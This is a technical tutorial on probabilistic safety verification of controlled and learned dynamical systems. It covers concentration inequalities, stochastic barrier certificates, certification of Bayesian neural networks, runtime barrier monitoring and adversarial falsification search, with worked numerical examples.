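The certified bounds so far assume the worst disturbance at every step. Under this assumption, the running example is unsafe at step 14, although the state can cross the limit there only after fourteen near-maximal disturbances in a row. If the disturbances follow a known distribution, a verifier can instead bound how often the system violates the constraint, or by how much on average.

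### Three quantities with similar names

A bound "in expectation" or "with high probability" can refer to any of these:

$$\mathbb{E}[v], \qquad \sup_{\theta \in \Theta} P(v > 0 \mid \theta), \qquad \int P(v > 0 \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

From left to right, the three quantities are the mean violation, the probability of violation under the worst parameter, and the probability of violation averaged over the posterior distribution of $\theta$ given the data $D$.

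Worst-case, expected-case and probabilistic bounds can differ greatly. Suppose the data leave two possible parameter values. One has a posterior probability of 99% and never causes a violation, while the other has a posterior probability of 1% and causes a violation in half of its runs. The probability of violation is 0.5 under the worse parameter value but 0.005 when averaged over the posterior. If safe runs satisfy the constraint by a margin of 1 and the others exceed it by 2, the mean violation is −0.985 and the worst-case violation is 2.

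The posterior average suits the operator of a large fleet whose machines vary as the posterior describes, because about 0.5% of the fleet's runs will fail. But someone who owns a single machine has either a safe machine or one that fails on half its runs. Bounding the failure probability for the worst parameter in $\Theta$ protects that owner and requires no prior. Adding the posterior probability that $\theta$ lies outside $\Theta$ to this bound also gives an upper bound on the posterior average.

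### Markov's and Hoeffding's inequalities

Markov's inequality turns a mean into a probability. If $Y$ is never negative, then

$$P(Y \ge c) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{c},$$

because the outcomes with $Y \ge c$ alone contribute at least $c\,P(Y \ge c)$ to the mean. For example, if the posterior average is 0.005, parameters with a violation probability of 0.1 or more can hold at most 5% of the posterior.

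Since $v$ can be negative, the inequality needs a lower limit $v \ge -m$, and then gives

$$P(v > 0) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[v] + m}{m}.$$

In the example with two parameters, $m = 1$ and the bound is 0.015, three times the true value.

Di Persio, Ehrhardt and Outaleb (2026), in *Stochastic Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, build networks that represent a system's stored energy and friction separately. Under an explicit condition, the mean energy cannot exceed the initial energy plus the energy supplied from outside. The condition is necessary because noise can add energy on average. If the mean energy is at most 1 joule and the system needs 10 joules to reach a wall, Markov's inequality limits the probability of touching the wall at any given time to 10%.

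Hoeffding's inequality is much tighter when many independent disturbances add up. It applies Markov's inequality to $e^{\lambda S}$, where $S$ is the sum and $\lambda$ is a free positive number. If a variable has mean zero and lies in an interval of length $r_j$, the mean of its exponential is at most $e^{\lambda^2 r_j^2/8}$. Multiplying these factors and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives

$$P(S \ge t) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_j r_j^2}\right).$$

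In the running example with $a = 0.95$ and independent disturbances, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the state at step 14 is

$$x_{14} = 0.95^{14} + \sum_{j=0}^{13} 0.95^{13-j}\, w_j.$$

The first term is 0.4877, so the weighted sum has to exceed 1.0123 to break the limit of 1.5. Each term of the sum lies in an interval of length $0.2 \cdot 0.95^{13-j}$, and the squares of these lengths add up to 0.3127. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound of $\exp(-2 \cdot 1.0123^2/0.3127)$, or about 0.0014, on the probability of breaking the limit. No earlier step can violate the constraint, so this also bounds the probability of a violation at any point in the run.

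How tight the bound is depends on how much of the distribution it uses:

| Information used | Bound on the probability of violation within 14 steps |
|---|---|
| Mean size of $x_{14}$ (Markov) | 0.33 |
| Mean of $v$, about −0.49, and its lower limit of −0.5 (Markov) | 0.02 |
| Zero mean, range and independence (Hoeffding) | 0.0014 |
| Full uniform distribution, in the same exponential argument | $1.3 \times 10^{-25}$ |
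| Exact calculation | $1.4 \times 10^{-26}$ |

Hoeffding's bound is loose almost entirely because it uses only the range of each disturbance. If the same argument uses the full distribution, the resulting bound is within a factor of ten of the true value.

The mean violation follows from the probability. The overshoot never exceeds $V^* = 0.0123$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[v] \le \mathbb{E}[\max(v,0)] \le 0.0123 \times 0.0014 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-5}.$$

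The simplest way to bound a longer run is to add up the bounds for each step. Over 20 steps the sum is about 0.007, and it grows with the horizon.

McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's to nonlinear models, where the state is not a weighted sum of disturbances. It has the same form but requires only a limit on how much each disturbance can change the final result. A Lipschitz constant $L$ provides that limit, since a change at step $j$ grows by at most a factor of $L^{N-1-j}$ by step $N$. When $L$ exceeds one, the limits for early disturbances grow exponentially with $N$, and the bound soon becomes useless. The verifier also needs an upper bound on the mean of the result, which is itself hard to compute for a neural network.

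### When a small probability is good enough

An engineer could reasonably accept the 14-step risk for a machine in ordinary weather, where disturbances do not depend on what would harm the machine. The largest possible overshoot is also small. A worst-case requirement would force the engineer to add margin or slow the machine to prevent an event with a probability of $10^{-26}$.

The argument fails if something chooses the disturbances. An opponent who sets $w_k = 0.1$ at every step is certain to break the limit when $a = 0.95$. A controller that steers towards the model's mistakes can also act as the opponent, because it turns the model error into a chosen disturbance.

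Assuming the wrong distribution can be almost as harmful. If each disturbance is either −0.1 or +0.1 with equal probability, its mean and range are the same as before, but the system now violates the constraint whenever all fourteen are positive. This happens with probability $2^{-14}$, or 0.00006, which is about $4 \times 10^{21}$ times the probability under the uniform distribution. Hoeffding's bound still holds because it covers every distribution with that mean and range, but it can fail if the disturbances are not independent. Suppose a steady wind makes all fourteen disturbances equal to a single value, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The probability of violation is then 0.006, more than four times Hoeffding's bound.

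Rare losses can also be too severe for an average to be a useful guide. If the limit marks a live power line, crossing it by a millimetre is as bad as crossing it by a metre, so the mean overshoot doesn't measure the harm. The probability of a violation still matters, as does the number of runs. A bound of 0.0014 on that probability may be acceptable for one laboratory trial, but over a fleet's million runs it allows an expected 1,400 violations.

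### Stochastic barrier functions

Adding up a separate bound for every step requires the distribution of the state at every step, which is hard to compute for a neural network. A stochastic barrier function avoids this by reducing the question to a condition on a single step. It is a function $B$ of the state with four properties:

- $B(x) \ge 0$ for every state;
- $B(x) \le \eta$ for every initial state;
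- $B(x) \ge 1$ for every unsafe state;
- $\mathbb{E}[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x] \le B(x) + \beta$ for every safe state.

The probability that the system becomes unsafe within $N$ steps is then at most $\eta + \beta N$.

To prove this, we freeze the trajectory when it first enters the unsafe set. While the trajectory is still safe, the mean of $B$ rises by at most $\beta$ per step, and afterwards $B$ stays constant. After $N$ steps, the mean of $B$ is therefore at most $\eta + \beta N$. Every frozen trajectory has $B \ge 1$, so Markov's inequality with $c = 1$ gives the result. If there is no noise and $\beta = 0$, the same conditions prove that a trajectory starting from $B < 1$ never becomes unsafe.

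The choice of $B$ makes an enormous difference. Three candidates work for the running example with uniform disturbances, each scaled to equal 1 at the limit $|x| = 1.5$:

| Barrier function | $\eta$ | $\beta$ | Bound for 14 steps | Bound for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x/1.5)^2$ | 0.444 | 0.0015 | 0.47 | above 1, so useless |
| $(x/1.5)^4$ | 0.198 | 0.00009 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| $\cosh(50x)/\cosh(75)$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ |

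The quadratic barrier already equals 0.444 when the state is 1, so even a system without noise would get a poor bound. The steep barrier stays near zero until the state approaches the limit. For all three barriers, the expected next value increases with $a$, so the values of $\beta$ computed at $a = 0.95$ hold for the whole parameter set, even if $a$ changes from step to step.

### Computing a barrier for a neural network

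Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, compute stochastic barrier functions for learned models of the form $x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + w_k$, where $f$ is a trained network that already includes the controller and $w_k$ is Gaussian noise. They look for a polynomial $B$ of degree at least two, because $B$ must be nonnegative everywhere and a non-constant linear function becomes negative somewhere.

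A program can check that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares of other polynomials, and a semidefinite program can search for such a sum. The network itself is not a polynomial, so the method first divides the safe set into regions and uses α-CROWN to enclose $f$ in each region $q$ between two linear functions, $\underline f_q$ and $\overline f_q$. It then replaces the network's output with a free variable $y$ that can take any value between them. For one state, the one-step condition becomes the requirement that

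$$B(x) + \beta - \mathbb{E}[B(y+w)] - s_1(x)\,h_q(x) - s_2(x)\,\big(\overline f_q(x) - y\big)\big(y - \underline f_q(x)\big)$$

is a sum of squares, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are themselves sums of squares and $h_q$ is non-negative inside the region. Whenever $x$ lies in the region and $y$ between the linear functions, neither subtracted product is negative, so $B(x) + \beta - \mathbb{E}[B(y+w)]$ cannot be negative either. The expectation is a polynomial in $y$, because the mean of each power of Gaussian noise is a known constant. The program minimises $\eta + \beta N$ over all these choices at once.

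Mazouz and colleagues tested degree-four polynomials on networks trained to imitate controlled systems. They compared the linear enclosures with plain intervals, which replace each linear function with its extreme value in the region.

| Learned model | States | Hidden layers | Regions | Proved safety probability, intervals | Proved safety probability, linear | Time, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
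| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 480 | 0.854 | 0.995 | 0.4 min |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.448 | 0.492 | 6 min |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.193 | 0.599 | 3.7 h |
| Husky wheeled robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 6.7 h |
| Husky wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 h |
| Two-link pendulum | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 0 | 0.088 | 26 min |

Finer partitions improved the bound but took far longer. For the cart, going from 960 to 3,840 regions raised the proved probability from 0.375 to 0.599 and took more than twelve times as long. Deeper networks gave weaker bounds, as expected, since the enclosures loosen with each layer.

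The horizon makes these figures less impressive than they look. For the pendulum with one hidden layer and 120 regions, the interval method gave $\beta = 0.531$ and a safety probability of 0.468. Since that probability equals $1 - \eta - \beta N$, the horizon must have been one step, unless the published $\beta$ is already the total over the run. If $\beta$ is the one-step value, the bound would be negative over two steps and guarantee nothing.

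Mazouz and colleagues strengthen a weak bound by adding a control input in the regions where $B$ rises too much on average, which steers the predicted next state towards the minimum of $B$. With linear enclosures, the control input lowered $\beta$ to $10^{-6}$ and brought the safety probability to at least 0.95 in all but two of the cases that needed it. At that value of $\beta$, the lower bound on the safety probability falls by 0.001 over 1,000 steps.

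The certificate treats the fitted weights as exact. To cover a model error of at most $\varepsilon$, a verifier can lower $\underline f_q$ and raise $\overline f_q$ by $\varepsilon$, which makes $\beta$ larger.

### Using several barriers in turn

When no barrier exists or the bound is poor, the usual remedy is to raise the polynomial degree, but the number of unknowns in the semidefinite program grows quickly with the degree. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) uses several simple functions instead of a single complicated one.

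Their interpolation-inspired certificate is a sequence $B_0, \ldots, B_\ell$, all of them at least 1 on unsafe states, with $B_0 \le \gamma$ on initial states. Each function limits the next one after a step of the system:

$$\mathbb{E}[B_{i+1}(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x] \le \alpha_i\, B_i(x).$$

Only the last function must satisfy the ordinary condition that its mean never rises. With two functions, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most $\gamma(1 + \alpha_0)$, where $\gamma$ covers the initial state and $\gamma\alpha_0$ covers everything afterwards. The bound holds for all time because $\beta$ is zero.

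The second idea, $k$-induction, allows the mean of $B$ to rise by up to $c$ in one step, provided it has not risen after $k$ steps. The proof splits the trajectory into $k$ interleaved sequences, each containing every $k$-th state, and adds their probabilities. For a single function that starts at no more than $\gamma$, the sum is $k\gamma + ck(k-1)/2$. Oumer and colleagues apply this relaxed condition to the last function of the sequence.

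Their small example is $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + 0.05w_k$, where $w_k$ is standard Gaussian noise. The initial state is between 2 and 2.3, and states between 1.6 and 1.9 are unsafe.

| Certificate | Degree | Proved safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier | 3 | 0.006 |
| One barrier | 6 | 0.108 |
| One barrier | 10 | 0.389 |
| Two functions | 3 | 0.141 |
| Three functions | 3 | 0.27 |
| Three functions with $k = 2$ | 3 | 0.395 |
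| Four functions with $k = 3$ | 3 | 0.495 |

Several cubics give a tighter bound than one polynomial of degree ten, but all these bounds are extremely loose. From 2.3, the next state has mean 1.15 and standard deviation 0.05, so 1.6 is nine standard deviations above the mean and the true probability of becoming unsafe is about $10^{-19}$. The bounds are loose because the system jumps over the unsafe set in one step, and a low-degree polynomial cannot be small at 2, large at 1.9 and small again near 1.

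Two larger case studies gave more useful results. On a predator-prey model with two states, the search found no single barrier up to degree eight, but two functions of degree five proved a safety probability of 0.856 in 14 seconds. On a model with four states, three functions of degree six proved 0.9997 in 207 seconds. Adding $k$-induction reduced the degree to five and gave the same probability, but the search took 1,739 seconds. The $k$-step condition composes the dynamics with themselves $k$ times, so its polynomials have a much higher degree than the barrier.

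All these systems have polynomial equations, and Oumer and colleagues leave neural network approaches to future work. For a learned network, the $k$-step condition would require enclosing $k$ copies of the model, as in symbolic propagation. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) mention a different extension, in which Adams and colleagues (2022) certify neural network models with Gaussian noise against temporal logic formulas.

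### Monitoring a barrier while the machine runs

A barrier trained on data may satisfy its conditions on the training samples but fail elsewhere or after the dynamics change. One measurement can refute a hard error bound, but the barrier condition constrains the expected value of $B$, so a single rise in $B$ does not refute it, and evidence has to build up over many steps.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use bets to accumulate evidence that the mean of $B$ is rising. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each step that $B$ will rise. If $B$ changes by $\delta$, the stake is multiplied by $1 + \lambda\delta$, where the monitor sets $\lambda \ge 0$ before observing the change. With $\lambda = 5$, a rise of 0.04 multiplies the stake by 1.2 and an equal fall multiplies it by 0.8. As long as the mean of $B$ does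 not rise, no betting strategy can increase the expected stake.

Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality from a single time to a whole trajectory. If the barrier condition holds, the probability that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A monitor that raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm per run, even though it checks at every step.

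The simplest strategy, $\lambda = 1/B(x_k)$, makes the stake equal to $B(x_k)/B(x_0)$, so the monitor just tracks the barrier value. This can be slow. If $B$ starts at 0.1, the alarm sounds only when $B$ reaches 2, but the system may become unsafe at 1. Cao and colleagues instead calculate $\lambda$ by dividing a discounted sum of recent changes in $B$ by a discounted sum of their squares. The monitor stops betting while $B$ is falling, so it keeps its stake for a later rise. It also never bets more than $1/B(x_k)$, so the stake cannot become negative.

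When a run has a fixed length, the monitor can vary the alarm threshold over time. In the default setting for 400 steps, the threshold starts at about 55 times $1/\alpha$ and falls to $1/\alpha$ by the end, which prevents brief disturbances at the start from triggering alarms. A threshold that starts low and rises reacts sooner but allows more false alarms. In one setting that Cao and colleagues tested, it raised the limit on the false-alarm probability from $\alpha$ to about $2.7\alpha$.

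The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed detections. Suppose $B$ starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.005 per step on average, with random changes of about 0.05. With the best constant bet, about 2, the stake takes roughly 600 steps to reach 20, but $B$ passes 1 after 140 steps on average. Cao and colleagues state that the monitor measures evidence against the barrier condition and does not predict entry into the unsafe set. They tested it on a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Combining the monitor with a preset intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs, and evaluating the barrier and monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

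### Backward recursion for Bayesian neural networks

The barriers above assume a single set of network weights. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights, so a probability of safety has to account for that distribution. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) compute a lower bound on the probability that such a model reaches a goal region $G$ within $N$ steps without first leaving the safe set $S$. They extended the method in the 2023 paper.

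The calculation runs backwards in time. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of success from state $x$ at step $k$. At the last step, $V_N$ is 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere. Before that, $V_k$ is 1 inside the goal, and at every other safe state

$$V_k(x) = \int V_{k+1}(x')\, p(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x), D)\, dx',$$

where $p$ is the model's distribution over the next state. If the requirement is only to stay safe, the same recursion works with $V_N = 1$ on the whole safe set.

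The integral has no formula for a neural network, so the method divides the state space into small regions and computes a lower bound $K_k(q)$ for each region $q$. It draws a weight vector from the posterior and widens it into a box of similar vectors. Interval arithmetic then pushes the region, the controller's actions, the weight box and the likely noise through the network together. If every region that the result touches has a bound of at least $c$ at the next step, the method accepts the box. After many draws,

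$$K_k(q) = c \cdot 0.99^{n} \cdot P(\theta \in H),$$

where $H$ is the union of the accepted boxes and $n$ is the number of states. The factor 0.99 is the probability that the noise in one coordinate stays within the range the method considered.

Each factor can only lower the bound, and the probability inside a weight box falls quickly as the number of weights grows. The main test model has 50 hidden units and 554 weights. If the posterior treated the weights as independent, a box containing 99% of each weight's distribution would contain only 0.4% of the total probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo represents the posterior by a set of sampled weight vectors, so the method can propagate each sample separately.

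Wicker and colleagues tested the method with two controllers on a point mass that has four state variables and must move around obstacles. One controller came from ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, they tried 100 actions in each region and kept the action with the highest certified bound.

| Obstacle layout | Learned controller: success in simulation | Learned controller: mean certified bound | Optimised controller: success in simulation | Optimised controller: mean certified bound |
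|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.94 | 0.789 |
| Three obstacles | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.94 | 0.597 |
| Five triangles in a zigzag | 0.815 | 0.189 | 1.00 | 0.710 |

Choosing actions by their certified bound improved both the certified result and the behaviour. The gap between the simulated and certified figures does not reflect conservatism alone, because the simulated figure comes from 500 trajectories while the certified one is an average over the whole state space.

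For four states, the noise factor alone keeps the bound below 0.96 in every region outside the goal. This is hard to reconcile with the result for the optimised controller and one obstacle. There, 80.8% of regions had a bound above zero and the mean over all regions was 0.789, so the mean over those 80.8% was about 0.98. Either a large share of them are goal regions, or the experiment did not apply the noise factor as written.

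The bound's reliability also depends on the quality of the posterior. Variational inference, a faster approximation that fits a Gaussian to the posterior, gave the learned controller a mean bound of 0.399 with one obstacle, compared with 0.212 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, and here its estimate of the model uncertainty was five to ten times smaller than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's, so the higher bound does not mean the controller is safer.

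In a separate test with small networks, the mean bound fell from 0.811 with one hidden layer to 0.621 with three. Drawing more weight samples raised the three-layer bound to 0.867 and took 1.5 times as long, which shows that much of the drop came from sampling too few boxes. Certifying one controller over 50 steps took six hours on 90 processor cores. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, and a grid with only two cells per dimension has 33 million regions in 25 dimensions. The 2021 paper nevertheless reports certificates for a simulated car with 25 state dimensions.

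### One weight vector or a new one at every step

The recursion averages over the posterior anew at each step, so, as Wicker and colleagues state, their model draws new weights at every step instead of keeping them fixed along a trajectory. If the real dynamics correspond to one unknown weight vector, the certified number applies to a different system and can be too high or too low for the real one.

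Redrawing the model error at every step is too optimistic when a constant error would accumulate, as in the simulations of Hewing and colleagues. For example, suppose a system starts at 0 and follows $x_{k+1} = x_k + \theta$, where $\theta$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the limit is $|x| \le 5$. Every run breaks the limit at step 6 if $\theta$ stays fixed, but only 13% of ten-step runs break it if the model redraws $\theta$ at every step. A recursion over the redrawn model could therefore certify a safety probability of up to 87%, which is correct for that model, even though the system with a fixed $\theta$ is certain to fail.

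Drawing new weights at each step is too pessimistic when a few weight vectors cause an immediate crash. If 1% of the posterior leads to a crash in the first step and the rest is always safe, a system whose weights are drawn once and kept fixed crashes with probability 1%. Drawing new weights at each step raises that probability to 39% over 50 steps.

A sound bound for a persistent weight vector has to keep the parameter outside the recursion:

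$$P(\text{success}) \ge \sum_i P(\theta \in H_i)\, \min_{\theta \in H_i} P(\text{success} \mid \theta),$$

where the boxes $H_i$ do not overlap. The verifier runs the whole backward recursion once for each box, using the worst weights in that box at every step, and then weights the results by posterior probability. The weights can still change between steps within a box, but this only loosens the bound. For an ensemble of five networks, it takes five recursions and one average. A continuous posterior over hundreds of weights needs a separate recursion for every box, and any posterior probability outside the boxes counts as failure.

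## Adversarial search over states, disturbances and parameters

Under uniform disturbances, a 14-step run of the running example is almost certain to be safe, yet a violation of 0.0123 exists. Adversarial search looks for such cases directly. Collect everything uncertain into one list, $z = (x_0, \theta, w_0, \ldots, w_{N-1})$, and let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of allowed lists. The task is

$$\max_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} v(z).$$

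The optimiser runs one simulation for each list it tries. Each list contains a single $\theta$ for the whole run, so the search avoids the impossible parameter changes that stepwise propagation allows. The search is difficult because there are many unknowns. The running example has 15, the slope $a$ and fourteen disturbances. A system with a disturbance on each of six states has 300 after 50 steps, plus the initial state and the parameters.

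### Gradient ascent through the unrolled model

Unrolling a model means writing its $N$ steps as one long function of $z$. If the model and the constraint function are differentiable, the chain rule gives the slope of $g(x_N)$ with respect to every entry of $z$ in one backward pass. The pass starts from $\lambda_N = \nabla g(x_N)$ and computes

$$\lambda_k = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\lambda_{k+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial w_k} = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\lambda_{k+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta} = \sum_k \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\!\lambda_{k+1}.$$

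The backward pass takes about as long as a few simulations, however many disturbances there are. Estimating the slopes by changing one entry at a time would take an extra simulation per entry.

Projected gradient ascent repeatedly moves $z$ a small step $\eta$ along the gradient, then projects it to the nearest point of $\mathcal{Z}$. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is a box, the projection clips each entry of $z$ to its limits.

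In the running example, the search starts from $a = 0.9$ with every disturbance at zero and maximises $|x_{14}|$. The slope of $|x_{14}|$ is 3.56 in $a$ and between 0.25 and 1 in the disturbances. With $\eta = 0.1$, three steps bring every entry to its upper limit, and the state reaches 1.5123, the exact worst case. Random sampling would need about $10^{26}$ runs to find a violation, even with $a$ fixed at 0.95.

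The choice of objective matters here. At the same starting point, the largest state of the run is $x_0 = 1$, which no entry of $z$ can change. The violation $v$ is therefore −0.5 with a slope of zero in every direction, and gradient ascent on $v$ itself would never move. The same happens at more than nine in ten random starting points. One remedy is to run a separate search for each time step. Another is to replace the maximum over time with a smooth approximation to which every step contributes:

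$$\max_k g(x_k) \approx \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \sum_k e^{\kappa g(x_k)}.$$

From the midpoint, ascent on this function reaches the correct corner. The approximation exceeds the true maximum by up to $(\ln m)/\kappa$ for $m$ time steps. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) uses $\kappa = 2$, so the excess can reach 1.35 over 15 time steps. A search therefore has to evaluate the exact $v$ before it reports a violation.

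Gradient ascent can also stop at a local optimum. If every disturbance starts at −0.1, the final state is negative, so increasing $|x_{14}|$ pushes it further down. The search ends at a state of −0.55, far from either limit. The usual remedy is to restart the search from many random points.

### Temporal-logic requirements as objectives

For requirements more complex than staying inside a region, the search minimises the robustness value of signal temporal logic, which is negative when a trajectory breaks the requirement. The value follows from a few rules:

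| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| $h(x) \ge 0$ at one time | $h(x)$ at that time |
| Not A | Minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | The smaller of the two |
| A or B | The larger of the two |
| Always A during an interval | The smallest value of A in the interval |
| Eventually A during an interval | The largest value of A in the interval |

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 during its first 20 seconds. The robustness of a run is 120 minus the car's top speed in that period. The throttle input is described by seven values spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle at the first three gives a top speed of 119.6 and a robustness of 0.42. Full throttle at all seven gives 120.2 and −0.21, a violation. The robustness value gives the optimiser a measure of how close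 the first run came to a violation, which a pass-or-fail test would not.

The rules can also mislead an optimiser when signals have different scales. Suppose the speed must stay below 120 and the engine below 4,500 revolutions per minute. At a speed of 100 and 4,450 revolutions per minute, the margins are 20 and 50. The robustness is the smaller margin, so the search works on the speed even though the engine is within about 1% of its limit. Dividing each margin by the signal's typical range reduces this problem. A different problem arises when a requirement concerns a signal with only a few possible values, such as the selected gear. The robustness then stays constant over large regions of inputs and gives the search no direction.

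### Search without gradients

Many simulators contain lookup tables, branching code or non-differentiable components. Black-box methods can still search them because they need only the value of $v(z)$ or the robustness. These methods usually describe each input signal by a few numbers and interpolate between them. In the car benchmark, seven throttle values and three brake values define the 50-second run. Any violation found this way is also a violation of the unrestricted problem, but the search cannot find violations that require inputs to change faster than the interpolation allows.

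Evolutionary methods keep a population of inputs, discard those with the smallest violations, and create new ones by combining and perturbing the rest. Simulated annealing follows a single input and sometimes accepts a worse one to help it leave local optima, but does so less often as the search goes on. Both can use hundreds of simulations.

Bayesian optimisation is better suited to simulators that take a lot of compute to run. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far to predict the violation at untried inputs, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then simulates an input where the predicted violation is high or very uncertain. Kötz and colleagues note that these methods scale poorly with the number of input parameters, which makes it difficult to search over a separate disturbance at every step.

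### Pushing samples outward with robUP!

Lew and Pavone use sampling to estimate the whole reachable set, without reference to a particular constraint. Their basic algorithm, randUP, draws $M$ independent lists $z^j$ and simulates each one. At every time step, it returns the convex hull of the sampled states, the smallest convex set that contains them.

Most random samples land inside the hull of the others and add nothing. The second algorithm, robUP!, therefore moves them outward by gradient ascent on

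$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(x_k(z) - c_k\big)^{\!\top} Q_k\, \big(x_k(z) - c_k\big).$$

Here $c_k$ is the centre of the first hull at step $k$, and $Q_k$ is the inverse of the samples' covariance matrix. This measures distance relative to the spread of the samples, so a position in metres and an angle in radians count on comparable scales. Starting from the $M$ random lists, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

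1. Simulate every list and store the resulting states.
2. Move each list a step $\eta$ along the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$.
3. Project each list back onto $\mathcal{Z}$.
4. Simulate the new lists and add their states to the store.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a chosen number of times.
6. Return the convex hull of all stored states.

The simulations within each round can run in parallel. On a spacecraft model with 13 states and uncertain mass and inertia, Lew and Pavone used 100 samples and one gradient step, because increasing either number further brought smaller gains. A planner using these sets found a 21-step path between obstacles in 875 milliseconds on a laptop.

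They also tested both algorithms on a learned model, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units that predicts four states. Over 100 combinations of initial set and control sequence, robUP! consistently covered more of the true set's volume than randUP, though coverage fell with time for both. The analytic ellipsoids became too wide over longer horizons. When there is only one constraint to check, some of robUP!'s search is wasted, because its objective rewards distance from the centre in every direction, including away from the obstacle.

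#### Why a finite run can miss part of the set

Lew and Pavone prove that the randUP hull converges with probability one to the convex hull of the true reachable set as $M$ goes to infinity. The samples must be independent, and each must have a positive chance of landing in any open region that intersects the reachable set. The proof relies on independence because independent attempts with the same positive chance of success succeed infinitely often.

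The gradient steps of robUP! make its samples depend on one another, so the theorem does not cover them directly. The result still holds because robUP! keeps all the original random samples and adds only reachable states, so its hull always lies between the randUP hull and the set to which that hull converges.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. If the reachable set is a disc, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon inside it, so it misses some of the area. The shortfall can be large. In the running example, a million random samples typically reach only about 1.1 at step 14, while the true maximum is 1.5123.

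The hull can also contain states that the system cannot reach, so a hull that touches the forbidden region does not prove a violation. In Lew and Pavone's two-step example, only states 1 and 4 are reachable, but the hull includes 2.

### A padded hull with a finite-sample guarantee

In *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021) widen the hull by a distance $\varepsilon$ in every direction and prove how many samples are enough for the padded hull to contain the whole reachable set with a chosen probability. The proof needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the complete map from the uncertain inputs to the state at a given step. It also assumes that the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the input set.

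Cover the input boundary with $D$ balls of radius $\varepsilon/(2L)$. If every ball contains a sample, each boundary input lies within $\varepsilon/L$ of one, so its output lies within $\varepsilon$ of a sampled output. The padded hull then contains the reachable set. If a sample lands near any given boundary point, within the radius of a ball, with probability at least $\Lambda$, then

$$P(\text{some ball is empty}) \le D\,(1-\Lambda)^M.$$

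For a neural network controller with two states, Lew and colleagues calculate that 1,400 samples on the boundary are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $L = 1$, with a failure probability of at most $10^{-4}$. A square with sides of 0.5 gives a similar number. Its boundary has length 2, so 100 balls of radius 0.01 cover it, and each sample has at least a 1% chance of landing in a given ball. With $M$ samples, the failure probability is at most $100 \cdot 0.99^M$, which drops below $10^{-4}$ at $M = 1{,}375$.

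This guarantee is about the engineer's own random samples and requires no distribution for the real disturbances. But it depends on $L$, which can grow quickly with the horizon. If each step can stretch a difference by 10%, $L$ is about 117 after 50 steps, and the balls have to be smaller by that factor. The number of balls also grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities.

The boundary assumption can fail when the map folds the input set. For example, squaring maps the interval from −1 to 1 onto the interval from 0 to 1, but both ends of the input map to 1, so samples taken only at the ends would miss every other output.

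### What a failed search proves

Suppose gradient ascent finds a violation from 1% of its starting points. The probability that 100 independent restarts all miss it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, and reducing this probability to 1% takes 459 restarts. In practice the share of successful starting points is unknown, and it could be one in a billion if the violation region is narrow, so a failed search puts no upper limit on $V^*$.

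Random sampling can establish more than adversarial search about the probability of a violation. If that probability were above 0.001, then 13,809 independent runs would all be safe with probability below $10^{-6}$. An engineer who sees that many safe runs can conclude with confidence $1 - 10^{-6}$ that the probability of a violation is at most 0.001. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states or disturbances, but it is inversely proportional to the probability limit, so a limit of $10^{-6}$ takes about 14 million runs.

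The engineer must draw these runs from the distribution the machine will face, so runs chosen by an optimiser do not count towards the total. The conclusion also does not cover the worst case. In the running example, 13,809 uniform samples would almost certainly all be safe at 14 steps, even though a violation exists.

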